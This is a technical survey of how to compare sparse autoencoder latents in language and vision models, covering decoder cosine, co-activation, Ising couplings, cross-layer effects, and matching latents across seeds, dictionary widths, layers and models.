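Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents (about 14 million ordered pairs), there were no violations on the web text used for training, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. In French text, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. The co-activation of these two latents changed with the text although the angle between them did not, so a claim about co-activation needs to specify the text.

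Training can also give a single concept two opposite latents. Dorrell shows that for data that varies along one line, the best SAE uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise it uses two latents with opposite directions, one for each side of the median. Other researchers had already found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, among latents that fire on 10% to 50% of inputs. In the ideal case, the two latents have a cosine of −1 and never fire together, even though they describe the same quantity.

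### Absorption

Disagreement also arises when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose an SAE has a "dog" latent that fires on every mention of a dog and a "labrador" latent that fires only on labradors. The labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, so Dorrell's rule requires a cosine of 1 between them. Two different latents like this can't both belong to an optimal dictionary.

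Feature absorption avoids the problem. The general latent does not fire on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. In one known example, a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short", which has its own latent.

To see why training favours this, let g and s be perpendicular unit directions for "starts with S" and "short". If both latents have activation z on the word "short", they add z(g + s) to the reconstruction, with a total activation of 2z. A single latent with direction (g + s)/√2 adds the same vector with an activation of 1.41z, which is 29% less.

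This absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the "starts with S" latent, but the two never fire on the same token, so they would seem unrelated judging by co-activation alone. The absorbing latent also has a cosine of only 0.71 with the "short" latent from an SAE that kept the features separate, even though those two fire on the same tokens with proportional strength and so have a co-activation of 1.

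*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* gives a version in which all three measures disagree. Suppose the general feature is twice as active as the specific one wherever they overlap. Each unit of the general feature raises an output score by 1, and each unit of the specific feature lowers it by 1. The separate "short" latent lowers the score, but the absorbing latent raises it because it contains two parts of the general feature for every part of the specific one. The two latents have a cosine of 0.45, a co-activation of 1 and a causal similarity of −1.

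### Counting joint firing

Many studies record only whether a latent fires, not how strongly. Suppose that one latent fires on a tokens out of N, another fires on b, and both fire on n. Two common measures are

Jaccard similarity = n / (a + b − n)

pointwise mutual information (PMI) = log(nN / (ab))

Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens with either latent that have both. PMI compares the number of joint firings with the number expected by chance. The phi coefficient from the lobe experiment is the ordinary correlation between the two on/off records. There are also two conditional probabilities, n/a and n/b, which give the share of one latent's tokens on which the other fires too. For 10,000 tokens, the measures might look like this:

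| Pair | a | b | Both | Jaccard | φ | PMI | Higher conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two common latents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Two rare latents | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| General and specific | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 1 |
| General and specific after absorption | 990 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −∞ | 0 |

Jaccard and φ barely reflect the relationship between the general latent and the specific one, because the general latent fires much more often. The conditional probability of 1 makes the relationship clear, since it means that the general latent fires whenever the specific one does. PMI tends to be higher for rare latents and can be high on very little evidence. For example, two latents that each fire once, on the same token, have a PMI of 9.2. After absorption, φ is −0.01, which is almost what you would expect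 from unrelated latents.

The results also depend on what counts as firing together. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens in the lobe experiment. Latents for Monday and Tuesday may never fire on the same token, but they will often fire in the same block, so only counting by block would link them as part of a topic.

### Direct and indirect links

Two latents may fire together only because both are related to a third. Suppose latent A fires inside loops, B fires in test files, and C fires on all Python code. A and B will then fire together more often than chance, even if they fire independently of each other within Python code.

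Bhalla and colleagues separate direct links from indirect ones with an Ising model, which physicists originally used to study magnets. Each latent becomes a switch sᵢ, which is 1 when the latent fires and −1 when it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of switches is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum covers every pair of latents and the second covers every latent. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be on or off together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on. It is zero when the two are independent given the state of all the others.

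In the Python example, if J is 1 between A and C and between B and C, and everything else is 0, then A and B each have a correlation of tanh(1), or 0.76, with C. The correlation between A and B is 0.76², or 0.58, although their coupling is 0. A graph based on correlations would therefore include a direct link between A and B that a graph based on couplings would leave out.

Calculating the probabilities exactly would mean summing over every possible on/off pattern, and a real dictionary has too many. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit the model by predicting each latent from all the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. They then look for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign and check whether each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions.

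Negative couplings count as links because latents that represent the same manifold can exclude one another. This happens when the SAE shatters the manifold, using a different latent for each part, and it makes the couplings mostly negative. If a small group of latents captures the manifold instead, they fire together and their couplings are mostly positive. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

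On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, the couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly when each input activated about 8 to 16 latents. In an SAE with 32,768 latents for Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, which the researchers hadn't identified before. But they describe this kind of recovery as unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

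Co-activation is also hard to interpret when latents are rare. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 1,000 would fire together on only one token in a million, so finding no overlap in a sample of 100,000 tokens doesn't suggest that they exclude each other. Conditioning on other latents can help, since a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent are both far more likely to fire when a latent for dates is active. But a dictionary of this size has 537 million possible couplings, and many will be estimated from few observations.

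### Nine latents and five measures

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with decoder cosine, conditional co-activation, PMI and the Pearson correlation between activation strengths. They picked the top three latents for each of three manifolds: colours, weekdays and temperature. A good measure should give high similarities between latents from the same manifold and low ones between latents from different manifolds.

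Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed to recover them. This fits the researchers' argument that latents for the same manifold need not have similar directions.

The argument is sound, but it rests on nine latents, which make only 36 pairs, nine of them within a group. The researchers present the result as similarity grids, without an accuracy score. The way they chose the latents may also have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. If they picked the nine one at a time, as in their reconstruction tests, they would have been unlikely to pick a latent that pointed almost the same way as an earlier one.

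The lobe experiment found that decoder cosines agree with co-occurrence in a test of about 16,000 features. This is much stronger evidence than Bhalla and colleagues provide, but for a different claim. The lobe experiment tested whether directions reflect broad kinds of text, whereas Bhalla and colleagues tested whether directions identify the few latents that represent one continuous concept. Decoder cosines can sometimes identify such latents too. Engels and colleagues used them to find the weekday circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. It seems reasonable to trust cosines for broad topics and to check small groups of latents against joint activity.

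Directions are also useful once you know which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues drew the shapes for days and colours most faithfully by projecting the model's activations onto the space spanned by the three latents' decoder directions. Plotting the latents' own activations, or the reconstruction they produced, was less accurate.

### Effects from one layer to the next

Another causal question is whether one latent helps activate a latent later in the model. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* tested this between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. The study focused on layer 8's MLP, a small network that processes each token position separately and adds its output to the residual stream. It used three SAEs: one for the stream before layer 8, one for the MLP's output, and one for the stream afterwards.

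The study looked for sets of three latents in which a "state" latent from before the layer and an "update" latent from the MLP together predict a "target" latent after it. It worked as follows:

1. Run the model on 20 million tokens and record the most active latents on each one.
2. Score each set by how much more active the target is when both the state and the update are present than their separate relationships with it would suggest.
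3. Remove the update latent's contribution on tokens where the state latent is also active, then encode the changed residual stream again.
4. Call the effect strong if the target's activation changes by at least two of its standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidate sets, 38,125 showed a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, the target's decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both the state's direction and the update's. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. Searching for pairs with similar directions would therefore have missed most of the effects.

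Strong effects were still more common when the cosine was high. Of the sets where the update and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. This is expected, since removing an MLP latent that writes in nearly the target's direction should weaken the target.

The word "strong" may be misleading here. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the study's formula implies, it will be tiny for a latent that rarely fires. A target that fires with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a change of 0.2 would count as strong even though it is only 2% of the target's activation when it fires. Some of the 38,125 effects could therefore be small in practice, and it would be useful to know whether the 88.0% holds for the larger ones.

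The paper also reports a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, between layers 21 and 22. The check covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates and found 12,139 strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Taking the 30,000 candidates with the highest cosine between update and target would have found 68.2% of the strong effects. Decoder cosine did much better in Gemma than in Pythia, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the Pythia test covered every candidate, not just the highest-ranked ones.

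### Does a good match have a specific effect?

In real models, nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to tell whether a latent with the right direction also has the right effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The study trained two TopK SAEs on the model's activations, one with K = 4 that worked well and one with K = 13 that matched the true features poorly. For each of the 22 features, it found the latent with the closest decoder direction and removed it. It then calculated

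ablation specificity = drop in the intended feature / average change in the others

A specificity of 100 means that removing the latent affected its own feature 100 times as much as the others. Across both SAEs, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of specificity was r = 0.657, so cosine accounts for about 43% of the variation in log specificity. Pooling a good SAE with a poor one probably raises the correlation, since the good one should have higher cosines and higher specificities.

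A later run, which controlled the randomness of training more tightly, gave a correlation of 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one. Cosine was therefore less informative for the poor SAE, which needed checking more. The run included only latents that fired for their feature, so it left out the worst mismatches.

In the original run, 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matches (77%) never fired when their feature was present, compared with two in the good SAE. Only one of those 17 passed the usual test of a cosine of at least 0.90, although the study's summary describes the 77% as a failure rate among features that passed it. In the later run, 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed the test, and three of those never fired.

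In both SAEs, the silent matches that passed in the later run came from pairs of features with opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998 in the artificial model, and the good SAE used one latent for both. That latent fired on every sample with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Because the study used the absolute value of the cosine, the latent counted as a near-perfect match for feature 8. The signed cosine, about −1, would have revealed the problem.

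Removing this latent had no effect on feature 8, but subtracting its direction raised feature 8 with a specificity of 310. A latent can therefore be useless for detecting a feature and still supply a good direction for controlling it.

In a test on an SAE for GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts had a matching latent with a cosine of at least 0.5. One of those seven latents never fired for its concept, but seven is too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

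### Coordinates from activity over time

Latents that cover a shattered manifold may have perpendicular directions and never fire together, but may still fire one after another as the input changes. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen used this kind of information to arrange dictionary elements in *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (2018). They studied artificial data and natural videos, in which the input usually changes gradually from one frame to the next.

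Their method gives each dictionary element a set of coordinates. The position of a whole frame is the sum of its active elements' coordinates, weighted by their activations. Training chooses the coordinates so that each frame lies close to the midpoint between the previous frame and the next one:

Pzₜ ≈ ½Pzₜ₋₁ + ½Pzₜ₊₁

Here zₜ is the code for frame t, and the columns of P are the elements' coordinates. A further constraint keeps the coordinates spread out, since otherwise the method could put every element in the same place.

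Suppose an object moves steadily past three detectors, which fire one at a time with activation 1. Their codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the rule places the second detector halfway between the first and the third, for example at coordinates 0, 1 and 2. Every pair of detectors has a co-activation of 0 and the same distance between codes, yet the coordinates put the detectors in order. That order comes only from the sequence in which they fire, so renumbering them wouldn't change it.

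Text doesn't usually change this smoothly. A passage about Monday doesn't turn into one about Tuesday at the next token, so applying the method to language model latents would require a different definition of neighbouring inputs. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) describes the transform in terms of neighbouring data points, and the transform also gives nearby dictionary elements similar values. For language, the neighbours might be sentences that differ only in a date or a temperature, but the resulting map would depend on which sentences someone chose as neighbours.

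### Which measure to use

| Question | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do two latents add similar vectors to the reconstruction? | Decoder cosine | Weights only |
| Do they fire on the same tokens, with similar relative strength? | Normalised co-activation | A sample of relevant text |
| Do they occur in the same passages? | φ over blocks of text | A sample of whole passages |
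| Does one fire only where the other does? | Both conditional probabilities | Enough examples of the rarer latent |
| Are they directly linked, even if they exclude each other? | Ising coupling | A large sample and a model of all the latents |
| Do they fire in succession as the input changes? | Sparse manifold transform | Inputs with meaningful neighbours |
| Does removing either change the output in the same way? | Causal similarity | Removing each latent in turn |
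| Does one latent help to activate another in a later layer? | Removing the first and measuring the second | An SAE at each point and an intervention |

Decoder cosine takes far less compute than the other measures, so it can be used to shortlist pairs for more careful testing. Such a shortlist works for finding near-copies, but it would miss perpendicular latents that work together. Co-activation is a better filter for causal similarity, since latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0. You can also avoid intervening separately on every pair by removing each latent once, saving the changes in output, and using them to compare it with all the others.

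## Can directions match features across dictionaries?

Decoder directions can match many latents between two SAEs that read from the same point in the same model, but latents that match in direction aren't always interchangeable. Index numbers don't carry over from one SAE to another, so any comparison has to start by pairing up the latents.

### Nearest partners and one-to-one assignment

To pair the latents, you compute the cosine between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other. If A and B are the decoder matrices, with columns of length 1, the table of cosines is AᵀB. There are two common ways to use it. Nearest-partner matching gives each latent in A the latent in B with the highest cosine, so several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one assignment gives every latent its own partner and makes the total cosine as high as possible. The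 Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every pairing.

Suppose the directions a₁ and a₂ lie in a plane at 0 and 50 degrees, and b₁ and b₂ lie in the same plane at 20 and −60 degrees. The last two, a₃ and b₃, both point straight out of the plane.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.87 | −0.34 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest-partner matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, which one-to-one assignment doesn't allow. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total cosine of 0.94 − 0.34 + 1 = 1.60. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 0.50 + 0.87 + 1 = 2.37, so the Hungarian algorithm chooses the second pairing. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, nearest-partner matching finds a counterpart for all three latents in A, but the Hungarian algorithm finds counterparts for only two. It leaves a₁ unmatched, although a₁ is closer to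 b₁ than a₂ is.

Nearest-partner matching can show whether B covers the directions in A, but it is less suitable for counting the features the dictionaries share, because it counts b₁ twice. The result also depends on which dictionary you start from. Only two of the three latents in B have a partner in A above 0.7.

The two methods rarely differ this much in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents with a counterpart was essentially the same under both. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two methods matched, where 1 means identical sets. But the Hungarian algorithm takes far more computing. Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, reported in a blog post that matching two SAEs with about 131,000 latents with it took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes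 of memory.

### How many latents recur with another seed?

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random initializations differed. Paulo and Belrose then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

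By that standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. EleutherAI's post gives 53% for what appears to be the same comparison, so neither figure should be treated as exact. The post also reports an average cosine of 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. This makes sense because the Hungarian algorithm must give every latent a partner, so a latent with no real counterpart gets a leftover one, and the encoder and decoder matchings are unlikely to assign it the same leftover.

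For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents without a counterpart in another SAE can still be meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another run would find.

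Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They matched features across dictionaries using the best one-to-one assignment and measured consistency as the average absolute cosine over all the pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. They chose the training settings that gave the highest score, so this shows what is achievable with tuning, not how an untuned SAE would score.

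The average cosine can be 0.80 even if many latents fail to recur, for example if 70% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% have 0.45. Song and colleagues found that the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. They also asked a language model to rate how similar the descriptions of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs with cosines near 0.1 averaged 1.7.

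### Ninety-six SAEs

With only two SAEs, you can't tell a latent that recurs half the time from one that almost always recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but about 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in no more than 5%. They call the first group stable and the second unstable.

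The unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers silenced four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but silencing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction much more. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

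Researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few latents recurred across seeds, yet many still had descriptions that scored well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned. Matching latents across seeds can expose this problem.

The type of SAE also made a large difference:

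| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency. Comparisons between SAE types should therefore state how they treat rare and dead latents.

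### Training length, sparsity and dead latents

Training for longer makes latents more consistent. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token and 56% with 128. With 256, only about 3% were stable, but nearly four-fifths of the latents in that SAE rarely or never fired. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

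Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found far less agreement in the same layer of Pythia-70M. Fewer than 2% of the latents in their ordinary TopK SAEs met a standard like Paulo and Belrose's across three seeds. They used dictionaries twice as large as those of Lim and colleagues and also required the encoder vectors to match. Neither difference seems to explain the whole gap, since fewer than 10% of their latents had a match above 0.7 even by decoder direction alone. Differences in training may account for some of it.

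A penalty on the size of the SAE's weights raised the shared fraction to about 35% of live latents. But with 40 active latents per token, it also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an SAE trained with about 1,500 latents from the start might do as well.

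Song and colleagues used artificial data to show how an oversized dictionary can reduce agreement between runs. When an SAE had twice as many latents as there were true features, its directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two such SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, several directions can reasonably match the same feature, and different runs may learn different ones. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either SAE missed the true features.

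Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two SAEs must learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Each SAE must reconstruct the data exactly with K active latents, no two codes with K active latents may decode to the same vector, and the data must contain enough different combinations of latents. The theorem they rely on uses a set of K × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose K latents from the dictionary. With K = 64 and 16,384 latents, K × C² has more than 360 digits. The theorem shows that a large dictionary can in principle have a unique solution, but it can't guarantee one for a real SAE.

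### Are the matches genuine?

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, but in a crowded part of the dictionary a latent might match a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the latents fired. The activations of stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best matches and at most 0.03 with those of their second-best matches. They also rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other, and no pair then reached 0.7. This is strong evidence that matching by direction found the right counterparts for the latents that recurred.

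The check mattered especially because crowded latents were the most likely to recur. Lim and colleagues measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. The stable one can be identified from firing frequency only 61% of the time, and from a combination of six statistics 87% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite relationship between crowding and stability, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that training always devotes latents to.

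### How a subspace can recur without its directions

Suppose a model's activations vary evenly in every direction within a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300. The closest directions are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match. But either SAE can reconstruct any point in the plane, and they differ only in how they divide it among their latents.

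Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. To test for it, you find the r perpendicular directions that best account for one SAE's unstable decoder columns, then calculate how much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable columns lies along those directions. In the example, two directions would account for all of it, while a random plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would account for about 0.3%. In the real SAEs, directions fitted to one seed's unstable columns accounted for nearly as much of another seed's unstable columns as of the columns they were fitted to.

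This recurring region is large. By one measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, the unstable latents used 59% to 65% of the space's dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any other SAE's decoder columns, so the result is informative mainly for smaller values of r. Stable latents used about 80% of the dimensions, but some of that difference would appear even with random directions because there were about five times as many stable latents.

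An artificial example shows that this explanation can work. Gerasimov and colleagues created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane, then trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of them. The 80 features recurred almost every time, while the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered something close to the plane. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model has the same cause.

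If the explanation is right, matching individual latents understates how much two SAEs agree. However, even when two SAEs agree about a subspace, a description of what the latent at 120 degrees responds to doesn't apply to a latent at 60 or 180 degrees.

### Dictionaries of different widths

When one dictionary is larger than the other, a one-to-one assignment has to leave some latents out. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, therefore matched each latent to its nearest partner. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They called a latent in a larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in a smaller one was at most 0.7. They called the others reconstruction latents, because these represent information the smaller SAE already has.

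They tested this division by adding latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, one at a time. Latents with a maximum cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while those above 0.7 tended to increase the error by adding the same information twice. By this test, 657 latents in the larger SAE (43%) were novel. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine of about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

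The right threshold varies between SAEs. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for a pair of Gemma Scope SAEs, based on exploratory tests. A threshold can also misclassify combinations. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, a small SAE has perpendicular latents for "blue" and "square", and a larger SAE has a latent for blue squares that combines the two equally. Its cosine with each is 0.71, so it matches both. A latent for large blue squares that equally combines three perpendicular latents from the small SAE would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new.

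Leask and colleagues handled such cases by linking every pair of latents above the threshold and swapping whole linked groups between SAEs. A group can contain one latent that splits into several, or several that combine into one. To break combinations down further, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into directions related to scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. These new directions resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, but they explained only about 55% of the variance in the original decoder directions.

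### Comparing layers

Using cosine similarity to match features between layers 10 and 11 requires two assumptions. The first is that both layers use the same coordinates, which is reasonable in the residual stream because each layer only adds to it. The second is that a feature keeps roughly the same direction between layers, which isn't guaranteed. If layer 11 removes a feature from the direction (1, 0) and writes the same information along (0, 1), the cosine will be 0 even though the information is still there.

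Scale also changes between layers, because activations tend to grow. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, developed a method called SAE Match that takes this into account. It multiplies each decoder column by the latent's JumpReLU threshold θ and adjusts the encoder to compensate, so the SAE's output doesn't change. It then looks for the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total squared distance between the parameters of matched latents. For two decoder columns, the squared distance is

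‖θᵢdᵢ − θⱼdⱼ‖² = θᵢ² + θⱼ² − 2θᵢθⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Every latent appears exactly once, so the sum of the squared thresholds is the same for every assignment. For the decoder, the method therefore maximises the sum of θᵢθⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), which gives more weight to latents with high thresholds.

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by asking a language model whether the descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, but the matches improved after layer 10. From there, similarity in meaning faded gradually but remained significant for about five layers. The researchers also tried skipping a layer by encoding the activation before it, moving each latent's activation to its match in the next SAE, and decoding the result. From layer 10 on, this did little harm to the model's predictions.

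These SAEs come from Gemma Scope and share a starting seed, which may have made them easier to match. The shared seed didn't keep the latents in the same order, since pairing them by index gave much larger errors than matching. But it could still have led neighbouring layers to divide up the space in similar ways. Repeating the test with a different seed at each layer would show how much of the agreement comes from the model.

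### Comparing different models

Directions from different models can't be compared directly. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so a dot product between their vectors isn't defined. Even models with the same number of dimensions may use differently rotated coordinates. If two models were identical except for a 90-degree rotation, the same feature might point along (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other, giving a cosine of 0.

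One solution is to run both models on the same text and match latents that fire in the same places. If the models divide text into tokens differently, you first have to line up the tokens. Another solution is to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several models or layers at once, so that each latent has a decoder direction for each model or layer. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* notes that crosscoders avoid the matching step.

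You could also compare the angles between latents within each dictionary, since rotation doesn't change them, but angles alone may not identify the latents. If seven latents for the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle in both models, shifting every match by one day leaves all the angles the same, so Monday in one model could match Tuesday in the other.

Properties that don't depend on coordinates can be useful without matching. Lim and colleagues trained their classifier for stable latents on Pythia-70M and applied it to GPT-2 small. Given a random stable latent and a random unstable one, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 77% of the time, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT-2. This worked only after they rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads; without that step, the figure was 41%, worse than guessing.

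### Matching one latent to several

A method called optimal transport lets one latent correspond to several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* gives each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, divided by the total for its dictionary. A transport plan then says how much of each latent's weight in dictionary A goes to each latent in dictionary B. If Pⱼₖ is the amount that goes from latent j to latent k, the plan should make this total as small as possible:

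Σ Pⱼₖ × 2(1 − similarityⱼₖ)

All the weight in A must be moved to B, and each latent in B must receive exactly the weight assigned to it. The similarity can be decoder cosine, co-activation or causal similarity.

Suppose dictionary A has one latent for base64 text, and dictionary B has two latents with the same direction, one that fires on letters and another that fires on digits. If the letters latent has 75% of the original's weight and the digits latent has 25%, the plan splits the original between them in those proportions. The Hungarian algorithm would pair the original with only one of them and match the other to an unrelated latent.

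Measured by decoder cosine, the transport cost of this split is zero, because all three directions are the same. Measured by co-activation, it is about 0.75 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45, because the original's co-activation with the two new latents is √0.75 = 0.87 and √0.25 = 0.5. In this example, the weights alone determine the plan. In a full dictionary, the plan must also divide the same weight among other latents, so a 75% share doesn't by itself show that a latent has split.

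The paper applied the method, using co-activation, to SAEs for a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Two latents from different seeds both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". On text about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore seems to cover nearly everything the first does and more, a difference that a one-to-one match would hide.

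The plan can also show where two dictionaries differ. In SAEs for three language models, the least active latents had about 10% of the total weight but accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost. This matches the seed studies, in which rare latents were the least consistent.

The paper adds a penalty that favours spreading the weight out, which makes the plan easier to compute. But with this penalty, comparing an SAE with itself can give a cost above zero, so costs are comparable only if they are computed with the same penalty.

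### Does removing the match have the same effect?

If two latents represent the same feature, removing either one should change the model's output in the same way. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find their matches in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

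For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution throughout an image and recorded the change e in the model's output. Li then did the same with its match, which gave a change e′. The error is

error = Σ‖e′ − e‖² / Σ‖e‖²

with both sums taken over 500 images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a match with exactly half the original effect would just pass.

| Setting | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed | Share of all pairs that passed |
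|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Chance can't explain these passes. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, and no match passed with an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random. Every pair that passed in these settings had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs that failed did too. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% of the pairs above that threshold failed.

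The geometry helps to explain why 0.7 isn't enough. Let c be the decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between the two latents' activations, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. If you compare what the latents contribute at the SAE's own layer, before the rest of the model runs, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

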